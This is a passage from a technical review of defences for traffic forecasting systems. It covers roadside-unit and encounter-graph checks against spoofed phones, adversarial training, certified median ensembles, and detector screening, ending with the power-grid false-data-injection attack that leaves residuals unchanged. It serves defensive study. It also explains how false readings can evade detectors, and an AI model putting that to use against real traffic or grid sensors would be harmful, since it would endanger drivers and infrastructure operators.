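A third source can help show which reading is wrong. If a roadside camera measures 60 mph with a standard error of 5, its reading is 0.3 standard errors from the detector's and 3.9 from the phones', so the phone data are probably wrong. But if the third source is a map service that buys the same phone data, it will also report about 35 mph, and the accurate detector will appear to be wrong.

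The operator also has to choose how large a gap should trigger an alarm. Lowering one source's reading by 10 mph, roughly what Zhang's attacker did on the Californian freeway, creates a gap of only two standard errors in this example. A network of 325 sensors that checks every five minutes makes 93,600 comparisons a day. With no attack, an alarm set at two standard errors would go off about 4,300 times a day, and an alarm set at three would go off about 250 times. An alarm set at five would go off by chance about once in three weeks, but an attacker could shift a speed by almost 25 mph without triggering it.

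Comparing the sources over a longer period makes it easier to tell a real gap from random error. If a 10 mph gap lasts an hour, the average of 12 readings has a standard error of about 1.4 mph, so the gap is about seven standard errors. This calculation holds only if the errors in the readings are independent. A detector that always reads slightly high would also produce a lasting gap, so the operator must first learn how far the sources normally differ.

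### Roadside units against spoofed GPS

An operator can avoid the tie by deciding in advance which sources to trust. Wang developed this approach at the University of Washington and called it infrastructure-enabled defence.

The version for GPS spoofing relies on two sources. One is a set of roadside units, which are radio transmitters at known positions that communicate with vehicles over encrypted channels. The other is the vehicle's own motion sensors, which measure acceleration and turning without receiving any outside signal. The check works as follows:

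1. Near a roadside unit, the vehicle calculates its position from the strength of the unit's signal.
2. Out of range, it estimates its position from the last such calculation and its motion sensors. The estimate becomes less certain as the vehicle travels on.
3. An isolation forest, the anomaly detector described earlier, examines the gap between each GPS position and this estimate, along with the estimate's uncertainty.
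4. If the detector reports spoofing, the vehicle ignores GPS and resets its position to the estimate.

The reset matters because false GPS data may have shifted the vehicle's calculated position before the alarm. Wang compared the method with two standard detectors that only discard further GPS readings and so leave the earlier error in place.

The tests used 53 simulated trips in downtown Seattle and the recorded trips of 15 real vehicles. The roadside units were 1,500 metres apart and had a range of 500 metres. One attack shifted the GPS position by a constant four metres. The other began with a shift of about one metre and increased it by 7% a second, to avoid a sudden jump. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of spoofed readings detected, and F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1.

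| Trips and attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the better standard detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, constant shift | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Simulated, growing shift | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Recorded, constant shift | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Recorded, growing shift | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

On the simulated trips, the typical location error was about 0.4 metres, compared with at least 4.5 metres for the standard detectors. Wang also simulated the attacks and the sensor readings for the recorded trips, so none of these results comes from a real spoofing attack.

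Performance depended on how far apart the roadside units were. Against the growing shift, F1 was 0.83 with units 1,000 metres apart and 0.62 with units 2,000 metres apart. Each unit has a range of 500 metres, so the closer spacing covers the whole road and the wider spacing covers only half of it.

These attacks are much smaller than those needed to mislead a traffic service. A four-metre shift can put an automated car in the wrong lane, but if the shift is constant, the car's measured speed does not change. Making a concert crowd's phones appear to be in another city would create a far larger discrepancy, which should be easier to detect. The harder problem is ensuring that the device runs the check properly, since a simulated phone would not run it. Raponi and colleagues point out that checks on a device protect an honest owner from spoofing but fail if an attacker controls the device.

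### Loop detectors against false travel times

Wang also applied the defence to the poisoned queue-length estimates described earlier, using wired loop detectors and the signal controller as the trusted sources. The times when vehicles pass over a loop, combined with the timing of the lights, show how a queue grows and clears. This gives a second estimate of the queue's length, independent of the travel times that vehicles send by radio.

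The method applies an isolation forest to the gap between the two estimates over three consecutive signal cycles, since random errors are unlikely to be large three times in a row. If this detects an attack, the operator uses the loop-based estimate. The method then tries to identify the vehicles responsible by fitting the delay line to many random subsets of vehicles, keeping the line whose queue length is closest to the loop-based estimate, and tagging the vehicles far from that line.

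The first results were poor, despite the dissertation's conclusion that a simple detector is effective. Much better ones appear in a later conference abstract by Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*:

| Measure | Dissertation, simulated traffic | Abstract, simulated traffic | Abstract, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
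| Share of attacked cycles detected | 60% | 96% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 58% | 96% | 91% |
| Queue-length error before correction | 18% | 26% | 54% |
| Queue-length error after correction | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of altered vehicles tagged | 21% | 92% | 74% |

The abstract does not explain the improvement and leaves the details of the detector to a full paper. The attacks in the abstract did more damage before correction, which may have made them easier to detect. In the dissertation, adding more measurement noise to the travel times reduced the detector's F1 from 0.59 to 0.33, and correction then lowered the error only from 28% to 25%. Relying on the higher figures would be unwise until someone reproduces them.

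The comparison may also add little, because if the loop-based estimate is accurate and secure, an agency could use it directly at every intersection that has loops. The tags may be more useful, because a vehicle that sends false data at one intersection deserves less trust at those without detectors. According to the abstract, checking vehicles at two intersections instead of one raised the share tagged by about 30%. But an attacker with simulated phones could abandon a tagged identity and register a new one. In the Waze study, one script registered 1,000 accounts in a day.

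Trusted sensors also cover only part of the road. *V2I Defense*, a project page on data spoofing by connected vehicles, notes that roadside sensors cover a smaller area than the vehicles' radios. The project lowers its trust in a vehicle whose reports differ from the sensor readings, and tries to extend these judgements to vehicles outside the sensors' range.

The defence also depends on accurate data from the wired loop detectors, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) warns that attackers may tamper with those too. If an attacker altered the detector data but not the vehicles' data, the correction would replace a true queue length with a false one.

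### Physical encounters between phones

A navigation service has few trusted sensors, but it has millions of phones that pass one another on the road. Wang and colleagues, who studied Waze, proposed using these encounters to find simulated vehicles, which never come near a real phone.

When two phones report that they are close together, the server tells one to broadcast a random WiFi network name and the other to report the name it receives. A simulated phone has no radio, so it can't receive the name from a real driver's phone. In highway tests at about 65 mph, phones in two cars completed the check 98% of the time when they were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

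The encounters form a graph in which each phone is a node and an edge joins two phones that have met. Repeated meetings give an edge more weight. An attacker can fake meetings between simulated phones, but can connect them to real drivers' phones only through physical phones taken on the road. The researchers call these physical phones gateways.

To find the fake group, an algorithm called SybilRank starts from a few trusted nodes, such as public WiFi access points in hotels. It calculates how likely a short random walk along the edges is to end at each phone. Most walks stay among real drivers because few edges lead to the fake group. The algorithm divides each phone's probability by its number of edges and ranks the phones by the result, with suspected fakes at the bottom.

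The researchers tested this on a simulated graph with 10,000 real users, 1,000 fake ones and ten trusted nodes. With a single gateway, the AUC for ranking fake phones below real ones stayed above 0.983, even when the gateway had 50,000 encounters with real users. The attacker needed at least 500 gateways to reduce the AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing. With 3,000 fake phones, the attacker needed 60,000 encounters, 120 for each of 500 gateways, to keep the AUC below 0.75.

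The researchers labelled the bottom 10% of the ranking as fake, and describe the result as highly accurate against fewer than 100 gateways. This cut-off labels 1,100 of the 11,000 phones as fake. Only 1,000 are fake, so even a perfect ranking would wrongly label 100 real users, or 1% of them. If 500 gateways had reduced the ranking to guesswork, the same cut-off would miss about 900 of the fakes and wrongly label about 1,000 real users. A service would need a better cut-off, especially for days when nobody is attacking.

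Small groups of fake phones are harder to detect. The AUC was 0.99 for 100 fake phones, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. With 10,000 real users, an AUC of 0.90 means that a fake phone ranks above about 1,000 of them on average. This gap is serious because one slow simulated vehicle was enough to create a jam on an empty road.

The method makes large attacks much more expensive, since 500 gateways is about five times as many phones as Weckert had in his handcart. But his 99 phones could have passed the WiFi check because they were real, and so could drivers' phones infected with malware. The results also come from an artificial graph, because the researchers had no suitable data on real encounters. Rural drivers and new users meet few other phones, so they might look more like fakes than the average user in the simulation.

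### Where to put a few trusted sensors

Most agencies can't monitor every road. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing where to send a limited number of sensors, such as surveillance drones. The method is for cases where an attacker is known to have falsified traffic volumes, but it isn't known which of several possible attacks is under way.

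They begin by calculating the best way to route traffic under each possible attack. Attacks that call for similar routing go into the same cluster, because the planner has little reason to tell them apart. The sensors should instead distinguish attacks from different clusters. On a single road, the score for telling two attacks apart is roughly

(difference in average false volume)² / (sum of the two variances)

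Suppose one attack adds an average of 200 false vehicles an hour to a road and the other adds none, each with a standard deviation of 50. The score is 200² / (50² + 50²) = 8. If both attacks added 200, the score would be zero and a sensor there would not help tell them apart. The method chooses the areas that give the highest score for the pair of attacks that is hardest to tell apart, and breaks ties by average score. Once the sensors show how far the reported volumes are from the true ones, the planner gives more weight to the attacks that fit those differences and recalculates the routes.

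Yu and colleagues tested the method on a model of Anaheim, California, with 416 intersections and 914 road links. They divided it into 27 postcode areas and defined 27 attacks, each adding false traffic in one area. The attacks formed five clusters, one of which contained the 20 attacks that made little difference to the best routes. Sensors in five well-chosen areas brought the travel cost close to its best possible value, while sensors in randomly chosen areas sometimes led to a much higher cost.

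The test needed few sensors partly because the planner was choosing among only eight routes between two pairs of places, so false data in most of the city could not affect its decision. The attacks were also very crude, since the paper defines them as adding an average of 30 times a road's capacity to the reported volume. Unless this is a misprint, a simple range check on the reported volumes would identify the affected area without any extra sensors.

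The method also assumes that the attack is on the planner's list and that false volumes on different roads are independent. The second assumption, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, excludes the coordinated slowdowns in Zhang's study. An attacker who knew where the sensors were could also choose other roads, so an agency might do better to move the sensors unpredictably.

### When agreement or disagreement misleads

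Two sources may agree because they share the same false data. The false accidents that researchers placed on Waze also appeared on Google Maps, so a driver who checked both apps would have seen the same false report twice. Similarly, an estimate that fills a gap using data from neighbouring detectors is not an independent check on those detectors. Before treating two sources as independent, an operator needs to know where their data comes from, including whether they share a supplier.

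Many roads have only one sensor and few phones to check it against. The operator can compare that sensor's readings with those of neighbouring sensors or with past readings. A project at the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility planned such comparisons alongside checks between different sources. But a crash also makes readings differ from past ones, and sensors in one network may share a database that an attacker can alter.

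Sources that nobody has tampered with can still disagree because they measure different things. In the opening example, the loop measures speed at one point, while the phones may cover a whole mile. If traffic moves at 62 mph for the first half-mile and at about 24 mph behind a crash in the second, the phones' average speed over the mile is 35 mph, and both sources are right. An operator who rejected the phone data would hide a real incident when drivers most needed to know about it.

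Delays between sources have a similar effect. If traffic slows from 60 to 30 mph in five minutes and one feed arrives five minutes late, the two feeds differ by 30 mph without any attack. The operator can match readings by measurement time, but then has to wait for the slower feed before checking the faster one. By then, a forecast based on the faster feed may already have diverted drivers.

An attacker who controls two of three sources can make the third look false. Controlling one may be enough to do harm if the operator discards all conflicting data. Wang and colleagues warn that if Waze ignored inconsistent reports, attackers could disable the service by sending them. When sources conflict, using historical speeds for that road may be safer than choosing which source to trust, although this hides genuine incidents.

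### The privacy cost of verifying devices

Checking individual phones requires the service to know more about their owners. The encounter graph records who has been near whom, possibly over months. The WiFi names are random and keep changing, so other drivers can't use them to recognise a phone, but the server can identify both phones in every encounter. Waze could already work out many of these encounters from the positions it receives, but the graph gives it a reason to keep a record of them.

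Raponi and colleagues consider checking each phone's hardware and SIM numbers with the companies that issued them. This would make simulated phones harder to create, but several companies would have to share potentially private data. The service could also compare a phone's GPS position with its accelerometer readings, nearby mobile masts and network address. An attacker can falsify all of these, though keeping them consistent takes more work. Both checks require honest users to hand over extra data, which a breach would expose.

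Comparing totals for a road avoids much of this. Raponi and colleagues suggest that traffic lights, street lamps and axle counters could measure traffic without identifying vehicles. A navigation service could then check whether the reports it receives from phones match those measurements, but it could not tell which phones had sent false reports.

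## Adversarial training and ensembles

Many roads have no second source to check readings against, but an operator can still try to make the forecasting model less sensitive to manipulated readings. Adversarial training trains the model on such readings, while an ensemble combines the forecasts of several models.

### The worst case within a budget

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the smallest error on recorded traffic. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest error after an attacker has done as much damage as the perturbation budget allows:

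minimise over θ: [ maximum over x′ of loss(f(x′; θ), y) ], subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's parameters, x the genuine readings, x′ the false ones, y the true later speeds and ε the largest permitted change. Whoever trains the model can design stronger attacks than a live attacker, because the archive contains the later speeds, which a live attacker doesn't yet know.

The small forecaster from the evasion section can illustrate one training step. It predicts the next speed as 0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c. When a, b and c are 60, 55 and 50 mph, it forecasts 58 mph, but the true speed is 60 mph.

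1. **Attack.** As before, the worst attack within a budget of 5 mph per reading lowers the forecast to 53 mph.
2. **Update.** Training keeps the false readings but still uses 60 mph as the correct answer. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (53 − 60) × the false reading, or −770, −700 and −630. With a step size of 0.00002, the weights rise to about 0.715, 0.214 and 0.113.

The same false readings now give a forecast of 55.1 mph. The forecast from the genuine readings has risen to 60.3 mph, so the most damaging attack is now to raise the readings, which gives a forecast of 65.5 mph. The largest error an attacker can cause has fallen from 7 to 5.5 mph. Because the worst attack has changed, the next step has to start with a new one.

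Finding the worst attack on a neural network takes several gradient steps. With five steps, each training update needs roughly six times the computation of ordinary training, which is a burden for a service that retrains every few hours.

### What RDAT adds for traffic

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tried adversarial training on Graph WaveNet with PEMS-BAY data. The error under attack fell from 6.15 to 2.54 mph, and the error on ordinary traffic rose from 2.03 to 2.12 mph.

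Two members of that team developed the idea further in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023). (This Zhang is not the author of the 2026 study.) In their experiments, attacking more sensors during training did not produce a more robust model. When they attacked a random 80% of sensors at each step, training became unstable and the model overfitted, while attacking 10% worked better. Choosing new sensors at random each time was also more effective than always attacking the best-connected ones, presumably because a real attacker can target other sensors.

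Their method, RDAT, makes two further changes:

- A second neural network learns which 10% of sensors to attack. Its reward is the extra forecast error that its choice causes compared with a simpler selection method. The error alone would be a misleading reward, because it falls as the forecaster improves, even when the choice of sensors is good.
- The forecaster also learns from its own previous version. Because the attacked sensors keep changing, a model can forget how to handle earlier attacks. RDAT therefore penalises the gap between the current model's forecast from false readings and the previous version's forecast from genuine ones.

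The table gives the MAE without an attack and then under an attack on a random 20% of sensors. PEMS-BAY errors are in mph and PeMS-D4 errors in vehicles per five minutes.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | RDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.78 / 6.42 | 1.89 / 2.19 | 1.80 / 2.02 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 22.4 / 84.8 | 23.7 / 26.2 | 24.4 / 25.7 |
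| ASTGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.3 / 111.9 | 34.7 / 60.9 | 35.0 / 57.2 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.9 / 88.6 | 33.3 / 39.8 | 34.3 / 41.5 |

Most of the protection comes from ordinary adversarial training. RDAT lowered the error under attack on PEMS-BAY by a further 0.17 mph, which is close to the standard deviation between runs of ordinary adversarial training (0.15 mph). On STGCN, RDAT did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training.

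The loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic depends heavily on the model. RDAT raised Graph WaveNet's clean error by 1% on PEMS-BAY and 9% on PeMS-D4, but ASTGCN's by 28% and STGCN's by 23%. An operator would have to accept the larger errors every day, whether or not anyone attacked. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), who studied attacks on forecasts of telecom data, describe this trade-off between accuracy and robustness as a long-standing problem in time-series forecasting.

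The tests may also make RDAT look stronger than it is. The attack took five steps of 0.1 towards a limit of 0.5, so it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction, leaving none to correct a mistake. Zhang found that attacks on undefended models kept getting stronger for the first 20 to 40 steps.

### Training for noise and missing data

In *SAFER-predictor* (2025), Liu, Jia and colleagues train a forecasting model on normal traffic, then fine-tune it on worst-case corrupted inputs. They call this sparse adversarial training, and derive an upper limit on the model's error at given noise levels. They report that it improves stability and keeps accuracy high under various disturbances. Their motivation is sensor malfunctions, storage problems and bad weather, so the method's value against a deliberate attacker is less clear.

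*Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) found less benefit from adversarial training, which slightly improved a forecaster's resistance to random noise but made almost no difference when 10% to 50% of the input data was missing. Training a model to resist one kind of bad data therefore does not necessarily help it with another.

### Protection against a different attack

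Zhang tested whether RDAT's protection carries over to the congestion-shaped attack, in which false readings imitate a smooth slowdown across neighbouring sensors. For comparison, Zhang also trained each model on the congestion-shaped attack itself. The last column gives that second model's error when the attacker also falsifies sensors two connections away from the target road, which the training did not include. All figures are the MAE on the target road, in the same units as before:

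| Model and benchmark | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | Trained on this attack, tested on a wider one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 25.6 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 21.0 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 34.4 |

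RDAT barely helped Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY. It was worse than no defence in five of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, including STAGGCN on PeMS-D4. However, it halved STTN's error on PEMS-BAY, and on PeMS-D4 it helped STTN more than training on the attack itself did. Zhang's description of RDAT as nearly useless against this attack is therefore too strong for STTN, an exception Zhang does not explain.

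The poor transfer probably has to do with the shape of the false readings. RDAT's training attacks push each reading in whichever direction does the most damage, so readings from neighbouring sensors can change in ways that are rare in real traffic. A model can learn to give such patterns less weight. But a smooth false slowdown looks like the start of a real jam, and the model still has to react to real jams.

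Training on the congestion-shaped attack reduced the error in all 15 combinations, though only from 30.5 to 29.3 mph for Graph WaveNet on METR-LA. Even the 14.3 mph error on PEMS-BAY is more than seven times the undefended model's normal error on the target road. The protection also weakened as the attack spread. STGCN's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 13.7 to 25.6 mph when the attacker reached sensors two connections away, and to 34.8 mph when the attacker reached those three connections away. An operator who relies on adversarial training therefore has to predict the attack fairly accurately.

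### False jams and real ones

Suppose the readings on a road fall smoothly from 60 to 30 mph. In a real jam, the next speed will also be about 30 mph. If the readings are false, traffic is still moving at 60 mph. A model that receives exactly the same inputs in both cases has to make the same forecast. With squared error, the best single forecast is the average of the two outcomes:

forecast = p × 60 + (1 − p) × 30

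where p is the share of such training examples that are false. If half of them are false, the model learns to forecast 45 mph. This halves the error during an attack, from 30 to 15 mph, but it adds an error of 15 mph to every real jam. Real jams happen daily and attacks may never come, so this could be a bad bargain.

Zhang makes the same argument but does not measure how the trained models perform in real jams. The argument also applies fully only if the two cases cannot be distinguished from the inputs, and Zhang's detector could distinguish them.

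Adversarial training could make forecasts during traffic jams much worse while barely raising the average error. If jams make up 5% of the data and the error during them grows by 10 mph, that alone raises the average error by only half a mile per hour. A better test would compare a model's errors during recorded jams before and after adversarial training.

### Ensembles against poisoning

An ensemble can limit the damage from poisoned data if the poison reaches fewer than half of its models. The operator splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the median of their forecasts.

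Suppose an attacker has corrupted three of 11 models. The eight clean models forecast 52, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 60 and 61 mph. The median is the sixth-lowest of all 11 forecasts. If the corrupted models all forecast 10 mph, the median is 55 mph, the third-lowest clean forecast. If they all forecast 100 mph, the median is 58 mph, the sixth-lowest clean forecast. The median stays between 55 and 58 mph whatever the corrupted models forecast.

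As with the districts in federated learning, the median protects less well when the clean models disagree. As a jam begins, eight clean models might forecast 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 58, 60 and 61 mph. Three corrupted models could then move the median to anywhere from 35 to 58 mph.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turns this idea into a guarantee for classifiers, which vote instead of taking a median. A fixed rule assigns each training record to a partition using only the record's own content, so adding or removing one record changes only one model. Suppose nine of 11 models predict a jam. An attacker who adds or removes three records can change at most three votes, so the jam prediction still wins by at least six to five. This holds for any attack of up to three records, even if the attacker knows the defence.

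Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, extend the guarantee to numerical predictions. If k of T models forecast at least a certain speed, and T is odd, the median stays at or above that speed as long as the attacker corrupts no more than R models:

R = k − (T + 1)/2

If nine of 11 models forecast at least 50 mph, R is 9 − 6 = 3. Corrupting up to three models therefore cannot move the forecast below 50 mph, though the forecast may still be inaccurate.

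The simplest version assumes that one altered record can change a model's forecast by any amount, so its guarantee covers only R altered records. Hammoudeh and Lowd improve on this by calculating how many altered records each model can withstand. If it took ten altered records to push any one model's forecast below 50 mph, an attacker would have to alter 40 to push the required four forecasts below that speed. The guarantee would then cover 39 altered records instead of three.

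The amount of tampering such guarantees cover depends on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added or removed training images. The figure was 20 for German road signs and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee up to half of their test predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted, and up to 30% with 4% corrupted.

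Partitioning can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee still applies if the trigger works only because of poisoned training data.

### A sensor in every partition

Splitting a traffic archive by time can make the guarantee useless. Suppose an operator divides 55 days of data into 11 blocks of five days and trains one model on each. An attack that lasts one day corrupts only one model, so the median limits the damage. But every block contains readings from every sensor, so an attacker who controls one detector throughout the 55 days can corrupt all 11 models, far more than the three that the guarantee allows in the example, and the models may then agree on a false forecast.

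The BackTime backdoor attack would have a similar effect, because each block would contain about 43 of its roughly 470 poisoned moments if they were evenly spread.

Overlapping training windows can also spread one false reading across many partitions. A forecaster with 12 past and 12 future steps uses each reading in up to 24 windows. If the operator assigned those windows to the 11 partitions at random, the false reading would reach about ten partitions on average. The operator can avoid this by assigning continuous blocks of time to the partitions and dropping windows that cross from one block into the next.

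Small blocks also reduce accuracy, because five days of training data do not cover a full week. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each record in several models. This does not help if the attacker's sensor already supplies data to every model.

The operator could divide the sensors among the models instead. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) presents feature partition aggregation, whose guarantee holds up to a certain number of altered inputs rather than altered training records. With 325 sensors and 11 models, each model would receive data from about 30 sensors, and one tampered sensor would affect only one model.

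This has a drawback for traffic prediction, because the median can filter out a real crash reported by one detector just as it filters out one detector's false readings. If a crash stops traffic at a detector, only one of the 11 models receives that detector's readings. The other ten have to infer the jam from other sensors, and if they fail to, the median will miss it.

### Ensembles against evasion

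Splitting the training data among an ensemble's models does not guarantee protection against evasion, because the false readings arrive after training and reach every model that uses the affected sensors. The ensemble then helps only if its models fail at different times.

Suppose an attack misleads each of five models 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, at least three fail together only about 6% of the time. If they always fail together, the ensemble fails 20% of the time, the same as a single model.

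Traffic forecasters are likely to fail together fairly often because they use the same sensors and were trained on similar archives, in which a smooth slowdown often comes before a jam. In Zhang's transfer tests, false readings designed on one model also misled the others. An attacker can also design the readings on several surrogates at once, which Zhang says makes them more effective. These tests attacked single models, so they don't show how much an ensemble's error would rise. There is little direct evidence on ensembles of traffic forecasters, and the case for them rests mostly on proofs and on tests with other kinds of data.

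An ensemble is more promising if its models differ in their inputs rather than their designs. Suppose an ensemble takes the median of three forecasts, based on loop detectors, phone speeds and historical averages. If an attacker falsifies the detectors on a clear road, the forecasts might be 20, 60 and 60 mph, and the median is correct. In a real jam, they might be 20, 25 and 60 mph, and the median of 25 mph still shows the jam. But an attacker who falsified both live sources on a clear road could produce forecasts of 20, 20 and 60 mph, and the ensemble would predict a jam that did not exist.

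## Outlier screening and anomaly detection

Screening is meant to find false readings so that the operator can discard, correct or discount them, rather than leave them in the data and limit their effect, as adversarial training and ensembles are meant to do. The simplest tests look at one detector at a time, while stricter ones check whether a detector's readings fit the traffic around it.

### Limits on a single detector

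Road agencies have long screened detector data, mainly to find broken equipment. *Designing a Comprehensive Procedure for Flagging Archived Traffic Data* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2019) presents tests developed for Wisconsin's traffic archive. The basic tests allow speeds of up to 100 mph and volumes of up to 3,100 vehicles per lane per hour. They also check occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the detector. For example, a record that shows vehicles but no occupancy fails.

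A false speed of 30 mph passes all of these tests. Checks that combine several quantities are harder to pass. When occupancy is above 30%, the Wisconsin procedure accepts only speeds within a band fitted to past readings from one freeway station. At 40% occupancy the band runs from about 10 to 25 mph, so an attacker could not hide a jam just by reporting a high speed. But the band covers only the middle 95% of past readings, so it would also reject about 5% of genuine readings in congestion.

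Another combined test works out the average length of the passing vehicles:

length = speed × occupancy × time / number of vehicles

If 100 vehicles pass in five minutes at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) and occupancy is 8%, the average vehicle length is 26.8 × 0.08 × 300 / 100 = 6.4 metres, including the length of the detection zone. If an attacker halves only the reported speed, the length falls to an implausible 3.2 metres. Chen, Qin and colleagues cite a study in which this test found 77.2% of invalid data, compared with less than 30% for basic checks.

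An attacker who also doubles the occupancy restores the length to 6.4 metres. The test is of little use for single loops, because their speeds are calculated from an estimated vehicle length and the formula would roughly return that estimate.

A rate-of-change limit caps how much each reading can differ from the one before. A limit of 20 mph in five minutes rejects a drop from 65 to 30 mph, but an attacker can spread the same drop over two readings. Zhang's attacker on the Californian freeway lowered speeds by about 10 mph, which would pass in a single step. A limit tight enough to reject a 10 mph change would also reject the start of many real jams.

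Some outlier tests run too late to protect a live forecast. *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007) describes how PeMS judged each detector on a whole day of samples. PeMS counted the samples with zero occupancy, occupancy without vehicles, or occupancy above 35%, and measured how much the occupancy varied. It then labelled the detector good or bad and applied that label to the next day's live data. An attacker who falsified one hour would change 120 of the day's 2,880 samples. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate number of bad samples from an otherwise good detector would never trigger a flag.

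### Isolation forests and one-class classifiers

Somebody has to set fixed limits, whereas anomaly detectors learn what is normal from data. An isolation forest does this by cutting the data at random. Suppose an archive holds six speeds for the same road and time of day: 20, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 mph. One random cut between 20 and 62 separates the 20 from the others about 90% of the time. Isolating the 60 takes at least two cuts, one on each side. The forest repeats this over many random trees and flags the readings that take the fewest cuts to isolate. In practice, each record contains several quantities, and each cut uses one of them.

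False readings can be harder for this test to detect when their values are similar. If the archive contains five false speeds between 18 and 22 mph, the first cut may separate the group from normal traffic, but isolating any one of them takes more cuts.

With a one-class SVM, the operator chooses what share of the training data to leave outside the boundary, say 1%. The false-alarm rate on similar traffic is roughly that share. If the training data already contained the attacker's readings, the boundary may enclose them.

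Both methods look for rare records, whether true or false, so they can flag a real crash and miss a false slowdown that resembles ordinary Monday morning traffic. This may be why both missed all nine of the poisoned points that Wang and colleagues kept close to real vehicle data, and why other detectors did little better than guessing against BackTime's triggers.

### From a flag to a response

| Test | On the training archive | On live readings | Usual response |
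|---|---|---|---|
| Range, consistency and rate-of-change limits | Yes | Yes | Drop or replace |
| Daily detector statistics | Yes | Only from the next day | Replace |
| Isolation forest or one-class SVM | Yes | Yes, once fitted to past data | Drop or review |
| Comparison with neighbouring sensors | Yes | Yes | Review or replace |

Operators can drop suspicious readings most easily before training, because removing a day from months of data usually does little harm to the model. During live forecasting, the model needs a value from every sensor at every time step, so operators have to replace any reading they drop.

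PeMS estimated a flagged lane's count from the other lanes at the same location. It fitted a straight line to past data for each pair of lanes, used the lines to estimate the flagged lane's count from each unflagged lane, and averaged the results. Bickel and colleagues suggest using the median instead, since some of those lanes may be faulty too. They also point out that the lines must be fitted to clean historical data. A poisoned archive could therefore distort the repairs as well as the forecasts. Caltrans describes a newer model that also corrects detectors that are consistently wrong and was tested partly on PeMS data.

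Down-weighting keeps a suspicious reading but reduces its influence. If a sensor reports 30 mph and the estimate from its neighbours is 60 mph, giving the sensor a weight of 0.2 produces a combined value of 54 mph. That is 6 mph too low if the reading was false, but 24 mph too high if the sensor had detected a real jam.

A person can review doubtful records in an archive at leisure, but a forecast that drivers need within minutes can't wait for one.

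### Residuals against neighbouring sensors

A residual is the gap between a reading and the value that other data imply. That value can come from the conservation of vehicles, since cars that enter a stretch of road must either leave it or still be there.

Suppose 150 vehicles enter a stretch from upstream every five minutes, 20 more join from a ramp, and all 170 pass the detector at the far end. An attacker makes that last detector report 145. The records now imply that 25 more vehicles accumulate on the stretch every five minutes. If the stretch can hold 290, the implied total exceeds its capacity after 12 readings, or one hour.

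Counting errors in detectors that haven't been tampered with cause the same problem more slowly. If the last detector misses 1% of vehicles, the imaginary queue grows by 1.7 vehicles per reading and passes the limit after about 14 hours. The operator therefore has to correct for known counting errors or restart the count regularly.

Chen, Qin and colleagues cite a review of nine American traffic archives, none of which checked data from one location against data from another. They did not recommend adding such checks. The checks take more programming and may require details of the road layout, and a mismatch does not show which detector is wrong. Those are reasonable objections if the aim is to find broken equipment, but without these checks an archive has little protection against a detector that reports plausible but false values.

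### False readings that leave no residual

Research on power grids shows a more basic weakness of residual tests. A grid's control centre receives more meter readings than it needs to estimate the grid's state. It finds the state that best fits all the readings, and raises an alarm if the gaps between the readings and that estimate are too large. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how an attacker can change the estimate without enlarging the gaps.

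Take two meters that measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. The best estimate is their average:

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 12 and 10 | 11 | 1 and −1 |
| 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 |

Shifting one meter's reading by 2 leaves residuals of 1, which the test may detect, but shifting both by 2 leaves residuals of zero, even though the estimate is further from the true value.

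For a whole grid, the relation between the readings z and the unknown state x is z = Hx + e. H is a table of numbers that gives the effect of each part of the state on each meter, and e is the random measurement error. The attacker chooses an error c to add to the estimated state, and changes the readings by

a = Hc

The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

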